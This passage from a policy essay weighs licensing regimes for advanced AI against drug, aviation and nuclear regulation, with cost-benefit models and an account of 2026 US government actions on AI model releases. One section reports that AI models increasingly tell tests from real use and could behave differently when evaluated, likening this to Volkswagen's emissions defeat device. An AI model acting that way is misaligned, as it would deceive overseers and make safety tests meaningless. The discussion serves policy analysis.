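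Enforcement is difficult even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of 85 follow-up studies that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed 26 of them. An AI regulator would also have to find developers who did not want to be found, including some abroad.

Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophe, and that the second is perhaps more important. They think approval could still work if a few large companies continued to dominate and if training still needed so much computing power that officials could detect it. They suggest learning from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reports, while researchers develop standard tests. American drug law developed this way. The 1906 act let officials remove bad drugs from sale, but officials could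 not veto most drugs before they went on sale until 1938.

They acknowledge that this advice has a weakness, since a catastrophe could happen before anyone has learned enough. In their own example, the veto came only after the elixir deaths.

### Certifying a model like an aircraft

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) instead bases its more detailed design on the FAA. A new agency would oversee any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, from the first plans until after release. Before training, the developer would predict what the model would be able to do at several stages of training. Officials could pause the training if the model turned out far more capable than predicted.

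During training, the agency and the developer would agree on a list of requirements and a test for each. The FAA's lists are specific enough to require that emergency lights work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also adds conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 needed 32 of them. Once the model was finished, officials would have full access to it and repeat some of the developer's tests. The approval would cover only a stated use, so the developer would need a new approval to offer the model in another way.

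This answers some of the objections. Predictions give officials something to check before the model is finished, and limiting approval to one version and one use makes clearer what they have approved. Salvador also doubts that a regulator needs exact probabilities. The regulator could instead require developers to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, provided the remaining risk was not plainly unacceptable.

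But Salvador himself counts writing a complete list of requirements and showing that a model meets them among the "deep" challenges that need much more work. He therefore disagrees with Carpenter and Ezell less than it first appears. His procedure looks workable, but nobody yet knows what to put on the list. Aviation regulators took decades to write theirs and added many of its requirements after crashes.

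### Why a clean test may mean little

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report found that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. Volkswagen exploited the same weakness deliberately when it equipped 11 million diesel vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. An AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. If it did, three million trials without a failure would put an upper bound on the failure rate only under test conditions.

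Testers can also miss abilities because they have not found the right way to use a model. In 2022 researchers showed that some existing models solved many more problems when asked to reason step by step. Connecting a model to other programs can have a similar effect. Qiao and colleagues warn that risks now arise from combinations of models, tools and surroundings, as well as from a model's individual answers. An approval can therefore become outdated even if nobody changes the model.

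Time is also short. FDA reviewers have six to ten months to decide on a drug, while outside testers of AI models usually get days or weeks. At METR's estimated rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow roughly three- to sevenfold in six to ten months.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) supports California's approach, in which companies disclose their evidence and government bodies check it. How much this helps depends on whether officials can discover what a company has left out.

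### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward than those of earlier 737s and could push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to push the nose back down without a command from the pilots.

The FAA, which lacked the staff to check every part of a new airliner, left much of the review of MCAS to Boeing's own employees. In 2014 Boeing had also persuaded the FAA to waive a requirement for cockpit alerts, and such waivers are one of the loopholes Salvador warns about.

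Boeing at first described MCAS as a system that would act only in rare, high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 its engineers extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far. The system relied on one sensor at a time. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not learn about the change, so the manuals for American airlines did not mention MCAS. Prosecutors later said that two of Boeing's technical pilots had deceived those officials.

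A House committee later found that Boeing had also withheld a warning from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had a financial reason to describe MCAS as minor, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down again and again. FAA analysts then estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian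 Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

American airlines could not fly the aircraft again until November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time they detect a problem, and leaves pilots enough control to override it. Pilots have to train for it in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA more control over the company employees who do its checking, and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. The next month Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. (A jury later acquitted the only Boeing pilot to stand trial.)

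The permit system still had some value here, because the FAA could keep the aircraft on the ground until Boeing had fixed it. But an applicant who knows more than the reviewer can get past the review by leaving something out, since officials cannot ask about a change they have not heard of. An AI regulator would start further behind than the FAA, which has more than 1,400 people working on aircraft certification and decades of experience with how aircraft fail.

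### Finding out more

Regulators can appoint testers whom the applicant neither employs nor chooses. Salvador recommends that officials repeat a sample of the developer's tests without announcing which ones. Suppose a developer submits 100 results and has falsified five. If officials repeat ten tests at random, they have a 42% chance of picking at least one false result. If they repeat thirty, the chance is 84%. Such checks would not have been enough with the 737 MAX, where the main problem was missing information.

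Regulators need the right to see internal test results, question staff and hear about every important change. Some bills in Congress would place evaluators inside AI companies. Employees can help too, which is why Salvador wants to protect and reward whistleblowers. A Volkswagen employee, defying his supervisors, was the first to tell regulators about the company's software.

Companies may object that wide access puts their secrets at risk. Salvador replies that the FAA has kept manufacturers' designs confidential and that these designs are not regularly stolen. But a thief can use a copied AI model's weights almost immediately, without the manufacturing that a stolen aircraft design requires. It would be safer for testers to examine models on the developer's own computers.

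A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a few users. The rule of three gives a rough estimate of the risk at each stage. After n uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3/n, so the next 10n uses could include about 30 failures, however large n is. A company can correct 30 small mistakes and compensate the people they harm, but if one failure could be catastrophic, even the first stage is too dangerous without other evidence.

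For harms that could spread widely and be hard to reverse, Qiao and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous abilities before release. They also want developers to set limits in advance and keep the means to take control of a system, return it to an earlier version or shut it down. A developer loses those means once it publishes the weights.

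## What it costs to make innovators ask first

A regulator reviewing a new technology can err by approving something harmful or by blocking something that would have done good. People notice the first error much more easily. Parents of children injured by thalidomide knew which drug to blame, but a patient who dies while officials are still reviewing a drug rarely knows that it would have saved him. Officials therefore get more blame for approving too much than for approving too little, which can make them too cautious.

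### The break-even rule

Suppose that a technology brings a benefit B if it is safe and causes a loss L if it is dangerous, and that the chance of it being dangerous is p. Approving it does more good than harm on average if

(1 − p)B > pL,

which is the same as

p < B/(B + L).

If L equals B, the regulator should approve anything that is more likely to be safe than not. If L is 1,000 times B, she should approve only if p is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Requiring a company to show that its product is at least 95% likely to be safe makes sense when the possible loss is 19 times the benefit.

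This rule is hard to apply to a catastrophic technology because nobody could safely run the roughly 3,000 trials needed to show that p is below 0.1%.

The rule also assumes that the regulator must decide now or never. Usually she can wait for a study. Suppose the study would catch a dangerous technology with probability s and would never condemn a safe one, and that the delay would cost a fraction d of the benefit. Waiting is better than approving at once if

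psL > (1 − p)dB.

The left side is the average loss the study prevents, and the right side is the average benefit lost to the delay. Suppose B is $10 billion, L is $10 trillion and p is 0.05%, which is low enough for approval. If the delay loses 5% of the benefit, it costs about $0.5 billion. The regulator should wait for a study that catches nine dangers in ten, because it prevents an average loss of $4.5 billion. If the study would catch only one danger in twenty, it would prevent an average loss of just $0.25 billion, and she should approve the technology now.

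Delay can also kill people. Suppose a drug would save 10,000 people a year but has a 1% chance of killing 100,000 before anyone stops it. A year-long study that settled the question would prevent 1,000 deaths on average but cause 9,900 by delaying the drug. If the drug could instead kill 10 million people, the same study would prevent 100,000 deaths on average, so waiting would be right.

### Fewer new drugs after 1962

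The best-known attempt to measure the downside of a stricter permission system looked at the American drug law of 1962, which made companies prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted the drugs containing a new chemical that companies introduced each year. The average fell from 41.5 in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

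The number of new drugs might have fallen without the law. To check, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948–62. It predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced. He also compared the United States with Britain. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

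Losing those drugs hurt patients only if the drugs were useful, so Peltzman used data on demand to estimate what patients had gained and lost, and checked the result against experts' ratings of drugs. He concluded that the law had saved patients some money on ineffective drugs, but that they had lost far more because good drugs never arrived. The net effect was like a tax of 5–10% on all drug purchases.

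Critics objected that Peltzman's equation rested on 15 yearly observations and that he assumed the same pattern would have continued through the 1960s. Research may also have become harder as scientists used up the easier discoveries. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States, but it also fell about threefold in Britain, which leaves roughly a factor of two that the American law could account for. Peltzman's partial answer was that the law could have discouraged British research too, because British companies also wanted to sell in the United States.

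Another problem is that demand seems to have been a poor guide to whether a drug worked. After 1962 the FDA had to check whether drugs it had approved for safety alone were also effective, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for years. The 1973 paper also left out the law's effects on drug safety, so its estimate of the law's net effect doesn't count any disasters the law prevented.

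Peltzman's evidence that the law reduced innovation is fairly convincing, but his estimate of the net cost is much less certain. Charles Hooper and David Henderson make the stronger claim, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, that the law led to "six decades of lost lives". That is plausible, but nobody can count the patients who would have been saved by drugs that were never invented.

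### Faster drug reviews

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to meet deadlines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% of those approved in 1985–92 to 3.5% of those approved in 1993–2000.

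Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even when they blamed the law for all the harm from drugs that companies submitted under it and later withdrew, they put the loss at about 56,000 years at most, less than half their lowest estimate of the gain.

The deadlines may have been more harmful than the extra staff. Daniel Carpenter, co-author of *An FDA for AI?*, and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were much more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and withdrawals are so rare that a few cases could change the result. The two findings are compatible, because a larger staff can review drugs faster without rushing before a deadline.

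The right balance also depends on the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how large a chance regulators should accept of approving a drug that doesn't work. The usual limit in trials is 2.5%. They put the best limit at 24–28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, and at 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly. A single limit for all diseases can therefore be too strict for some patients and too lenient for others.

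Covid-19 was an extreme case, because thousands of people were dying a day while companies tested vaccines. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had larger net benefits than any earlier change of this kind. It also finds that when Congress made it easier to sell generic drugs in 2017, more companies entered the market and prices fell. The likely loss of some innovation was smaller than the gain to patients.

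### Nuclear construction costs

American reactors became much more expensive to build during the 1970s and 1980s. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, argued in 1990 that tightening safety rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, not counting inflation. When the NRC changed a requirement, builders sometimes had to redesign or replace finished work while interest accumulated on their loans. A year's delay on a half-built plant with $5 billion of debt at 8% adds $400 million in interest alone.

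More recent work finds several causes. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues reported in the journal *Joule* in 2020 that more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings, the thick shells that hold in radioactive material after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that increase. Regulation may also account for some of the soft costs, since inspections and paperwork need staff, so it is hard to separate the effects of regulation from those of poor management.

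In 2016, Jessica Lovering and colleagues compared the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries and found that the sharp American increase was unusual. Costs had fallen in South Korea, although critics distrust the Korean figures because they came from the industry. South Korea also licenses its reactors, so licensing alone does not make them unaffordable. Building the same design repeatedly, with experienced workers and stable rules, seems to matter a great deal for cost.

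The newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, suggest that licensing is only one reason nuclear plants take so long and cost so much to build. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed them in 2012 after a review of about four years. They opened in 2023 and 2024, roughly seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. The builders had started before the detailed design was finished, and Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt in 2017.

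To the extent that safety rules made reactors more expensive, they also contributed to deaths, because utilities that did not build reactors often burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills people every year even without an accident. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide since 1971. A rule that prevents one reactor accident but keeps dozens of coal plants running could easily cause more deaths than it prevents.

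### The nuclear licensing reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The order, *Executive Order 14300* (2025), states that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed, but that only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Regulation was only one reason for the decline. Electricity demand also grew more slowly after the 1970s, and interest rates rose.

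The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) gave the NRC 18 months to finish its reform and required it to balance safety against the benefits of nuclear energy, so the NRC must now count B as well as L in the break-even rule. It must also decide on any new reactor within 18 months. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* enforces such deadlines by capping the hourly fees that the agency can collect from applicants. A late review therefore costs the NRC money, but the cap does not mean that an application is automatically approved when the NRC misses its deadline.

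In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In September it proposed changes to licensing and oversight that would cover both existing and new plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). It finalized its first major change on 22 October, a month before the deadline for the whole project.

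The October rule lets companies reuse test results from reactors that the Energy or War Department has already authorised. The NRC is supposed to concentrate on risks that the commercial version adds. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). If officials check those differences properly, the rule saves time with little loss of safety.

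Two other changes give reviewers and opponents fewer chances to find a mistake. A rule finalised on 30 October is meant to resolve most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months, Newsroom America reports. In November the NRC narrowed the work of its independent safety committee to novel designs and issues that matter for safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee will have more time for unfamiliar dangers, but it could miss a serious flaw in a design that looks routine.

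These changes are too recent for any power plant to have been built under them. Vogtle suggests that faster licensing will save less than its supporters hope unless construction improves too. The work on drug deadlines also suggests that the NRC should have enough staff to finish its reviews early.

### Thierer's defence of permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer would go beyond speeding up reviews and require permission only in exceptional cases. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he builds on Wildavsky's case for trial and error and argues that a rule against using a product early also prevents the experience that would have made it safer.

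Thierer adds that rules written in advance restrict products because of harms that never happen and miss harms that nobody predicted. These rules also tend to stay in place. He cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations. The loss to innovation is hard to see, because nobody can point to the inventions that people gave up on.

Requiring permission could still do enormous harm. As evidence, Thierer (2020) points in *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation* to the long escape from hunger, poverty and early death, which he attributes to people applying new knowledge through trial and error. Slowing that process even slightly may do more harm over a century than most accidents do.

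Thierer still wants people to be protected. Victims can sue, agencies can recall dangerous products, and consumer law already punishes fraud. The Mercatus Center's *Soft Law* summarises his case for adding codes of conduct, technical standards and private certification, which are much quicker to revise than statutes. Most of these are unenforceable, but he thinks they are better than strict rules that keep useful products off the market.

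Prior approval can also prolong old dangers. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* (2017) describes how environmental agencies have set stricter standards for new plants than for existing ones. This makes sense at first because adding pollution controls to an old plant costs more, but it also makes a cleaner replacement more expensive and can keep the old plant running longer.

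Thierer makes an exception for the gravest risks. He would allow the strictest controls when harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons already qualify, and he accepts limits on nuclear and chemical technologies. The GW center quotes an earlier version, in which the case for precaution is strongest if harm could be "clear, catastrophic, immediate, and irreversible". Because the later version uses "or" instead of "and", it could cover an AI model that might help someone start a pandemic next year. That harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, but it is neither clear nor immediate, so it doesn't meet all four of the earlier conditions.

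Thierer's demand that critics demonstrate the danger is reasonable for most AI products, whose mistakes are small and fixable. But the break-even rule can justify refusing permission for a technology that could cause a catastrophe when the chance of disaster is 0.1%, and nobody can demonstrate a risk that small in a technology with no track record. A supporter of narrow licences could accept Thierer's default and his exception, and disagree only about how much evidence the exception requires.

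### The precautionary principle

In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and issued a statement of the precautionary principle that put the burden of proof on the innovator. It called for precautions against threats to health or the environment even before scientists had fully established cause and effect. The milder Rio Declaration of 1992 had said only that a lack of full certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

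Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option. A regulator who refuses a reactor for fear of an accident may cause more deaths from coal smoke, and one who delays a drug for fear of poisoning patients may leave others to die of their disease. Sunstein argued that the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others, especially when one danger is new or easy to picture.

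Sunstein still defended a narrower principle for catastrophes. If nobody can put meaningful probabilities on the worst outcomes, regulators may sometimes choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. Suppose refusing a technology could cost at most $100 billion and approving it could cost as much as $10 trillion. Under maximin, regulators would refuse it, however large the likely gain from approval. Sunstein did not want regulators to use this rule everywhere, since it leaves out benefits, and he insisted that they consider the cost of a precaution and any new dangers it creates.

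In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave three conditions for using maximin: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face a realistic chance of an unacceptable outcome under the alternatives. Mirror bacteria fit these conditions fairly well, because scientists can probably get most of the medical benefits from mirror molecules without making a whole organism. Advanced AI fits less well, because many people care a great deal about what it might do for medicine.

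### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found a different problem with ordinary cost-benefit analysis when he studied climate change. The average loss from a risk can be infinite even if every possible disaster is very unlikely. Suppose that each step up in severity makes a disaster ten times less likely but five times as harmful. Each step adds half as much to the average loss as the one before, and the total stays finite. If each step instead makes the disaster twenty times as harmful, it adds twice as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

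Weitzman's dismal theorem, published in 2009, shows how this can happen in a standard economic model. Economists usually assume that a dollar is worth more to people when they are poorer, and in this model its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People also have too little data to rule out extreme outcomes, so the probabilities have a "fat tail", shrinking slowly as the outcomes get worse. Together, these assumptions can imply that society should give up an unlimited amount today to make the worst futures slightly less bad.

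Weitzman did not think anyone should literally do that. An economist can get a finite answer by capping the harm, for example by putting a value on the survival of civilisation. But the answer then depends heavily on the cap, and economists can't determine the cap by experiment.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Taken literally, its assumption about consumption implies that society would spend nearly everything it had to remove a minute chance of extinction, but people do not spend that way to prevent asteroid strikes. Nordhaus also noted that governments can learn and change course. When he put extreme assumptions into his own model of the climate and the economy, catastrophe required a very sensitive climate, rapidly rising damage and a failure to respond.

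Nordhaus's point about changing course is strong for slow warming but much weaker for a pathogen that spreads within weeks. His objection to the infinite result applies to both. A regulator who treats every conceivable extinction as infinitely bad would also have to ask whether refusing a technology could lead to extinction, and she would again face the paralysis Sunstein describes. The dismal theorem is a good reason to examine the worst cases and state the assumed limit on harm, but a regulator can't use it alone to decide which technologies to refuse.

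### A model in which slower is better

Caution can also make sense when the possible losses are finite. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy that can replace an old technology with a faster-growing one, sector by sector. No one knows in advance whether the new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back.

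A sector should adopt the new technology once the yearly gain exceeds

μ × λ × η × D.

Here μ is the current believed probability that a disaster exists, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it did, η is the chance that the sector would be stuck, and D is the loss from being stuck, with future years discounted. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so the expected yearly loss starts at 0.5% of D. Each year without a disaster lowers μ. By Bayes' rule, it falls to about 8% after twenty such years and 3% after forty.

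It is therefore best to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up adoption later. With damages of one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future.

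These numbers are sensitive to the discount rate, which is 4% in the example. For a sector whose damage would be three times its output, the expected yearly loss at the start is about 96% of a year's output at the lower growth rate and about 525% at the higher one. At a 6% discount rate, those figures would fall to about 42% and 58%. Much of the extra caution about faster growth comes from setting the higher growth rate almost equal to the discount rate.

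The result also depends on the damages being large. If a disaster would cost a sector less than the new technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger over time, however little they use the technology. Gans (2024) shows that if people learn mainly from use, faster adoption can be better because it reveals harms sooner, especially when adoption is reversible. As a compromise, a Project Syndicate article recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage.

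Companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until a set date while leaving other sectors free to use it. The second option resembles a narrow permission system, but it controls only where people use a technology, so it would not help if the danger came from developing it.

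### Delaying advanced AI

Acemoglu and Lensman measure the output lost to delay, but delay could also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that AI far more capable than humans might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom's earlier work supplied much of the case for preventing catastrophe, but in this paper he considers only the interests of people already alive.

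He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. This is the break-even rule with a benefit of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. The limit depends on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, it would fall to 33%.

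In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many people care about. Including them makes L far larger and could bring the acceptable risk down to a tiny fraction of 1%. Haggstrom also doubts that most people would trade even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster for a chance to live a thousand years. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk. Bostrom considers people's aversion to gambling with their lives, which lengthens the best delay somewhat, but he does not discuss consent.

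The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. A rough calculation shows why. If superintelligence would prevent every death, delaying it by a year would allow about 62 million deaths, or about 0.75% of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points.

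Whether a year can achieve that depends on how researchers use it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that can delay its progress by up to a year. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research before resuming development, the chance can fall to 8%, but the developer loses 13% of the value of its services over five years. These figures come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. If the research is only slightly more than half as productive as he assumes, the developer cannot meet both a monthly limit on risk and the one-year limit on delay.

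The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence could otherwise arrive in 2030, that would mean ten years of deaths that superintelligence might have prevented, so the delay would have to lower the risk by about 7.5 percentage points to be justified. Someone who thinks the risk is 75% will easily accept that, while someone who thinks it is 2% will not, unless they also count future generations.

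In many scenarios, Bostrom prefers to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. He warns that a badly run pause could waste this time on paperwork or begin too early to be useful. In a version of the model with safety tests, the best policy sets no fixed launch date. Developers launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they don't. This policy is close to a permission system with a check before release, and Bostrom notes that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

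## Who controls the regulator: AI releases in the United States in 2026

Officials who can refuse a technology may do so for reasons other than test results, such as protecting established companies from competition, rewarding friends and punishing enemies, or giving in to political pressure. In 2026 the American government held back several AI models without a licensing law, and critics on the left and the right feared that it would abuse this power.

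### Capture, favouritism and pressure

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it mostly works for their benefit. Established companies especially value protection from new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

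Economists call this capture, and it happens because a few companies gain a lot while many customers each lose a little. Suppose a rule that keeps out new AI developers earns five companies an extra $200 million each per year and costs 300 million customers $5 each per year. Customers lose $1.5 billion in total, while the companies gain $1 billion. But each company has good reason to spend millions lobbying for the rule, and hardly any customer would spend an afternoon fighting it.

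Much of Stigler's evidence came from rules on prices and market entry, so his argument does not show that safety licences are useless. When Congress began to remove those rules for airlines in 1978, it kept the FAA's safety certificates. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), think people allege capture more often than they prove it. They also treat capture as a matter of degree, which means good rules can reduce it.

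Favouritism helps some companies and hurts others, and it can hurt large ones too. During Donald Trump's first term, American companies could ask officials to exempt them from tariffs on Chinese goods. Veljko Fotak and colleagues studied about 7,000 of these requests in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*. Companies that had given money to Republicans were more likely to get an exemption, and those that had given to Democrats less likely.

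Officials can also overrule a regulator's experts for political reasons. In 2011 the FDA was ready to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription, but the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled it. A federal judge reversed her decision in 2013 and called it politically motivated. He could do so partly because the FDA had put its scientific reasons in writing.

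### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Such a model could help banks and hospitals repair their systems or help attackers break into them, as the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains. In May the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, announced that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

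Trump was meanwhile considering an executive order that would have given the government 90 days to review a model. He rejected that draft because he worried it would stifle innovation. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, helped persuade him. Sacks dropped his opposition once the review period had been cut to 30 days.

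Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they and the government choose together. The order states that none of this authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

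The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order did not define a covered frontier model and provided no new money. Developers could also decline to take part. Because the tests measured only hacking ability, a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* found that the 30 days come before a release to trusted partners, and that the order does not limit how long those partners can keep the model to themselves. The government and a few companies could therefore keep a powerful model out of public use indefinitely, if the developer agreed.

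### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its new Mythos 5 model, on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The Brennan Center reports that the apparent reason was another company's warning about a loophole in the models' limits on finding software flaws. Foreign adversaries might have exploited the loophole.

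Anthropic withdrew both models from public use. The directive concerned only foreigners, but an online service cannot easily tell which users are American citizens. The order's testing process did not exist yet, so the government was not acting on its results.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The company said the government had requested this and that it had told the government who the partners were, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to let everyone use the model. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that by the next day the government had lifted part of its ban on Anthropic's models, and OpenAI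 had agreed to let officials screen GPT-5.6's users.

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. On 17 July CNBC, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the government was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both developers had previously chosen who joined their early-access programmes. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary" (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

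### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the review framework on 1 August and showed it to leading AI companies at the White House three days later, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, described some of its contents, based on press reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose a national security risk. Her source said it did not clearly define either condition.

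A developer would submit a model when it was nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies would examine it for up to 30 days. During that time, the developer would have to limit its employees' access to the model. That could reduce the danger from internal use, which most proposals for pre-release checks do not address. But a review just before launch would still miss accidents in earlier testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

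In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered, who had read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such sharing matters for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models.

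### The accord and the task force

On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president favoured working with the companies over regulating them. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and in effect lets companies police themselves, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

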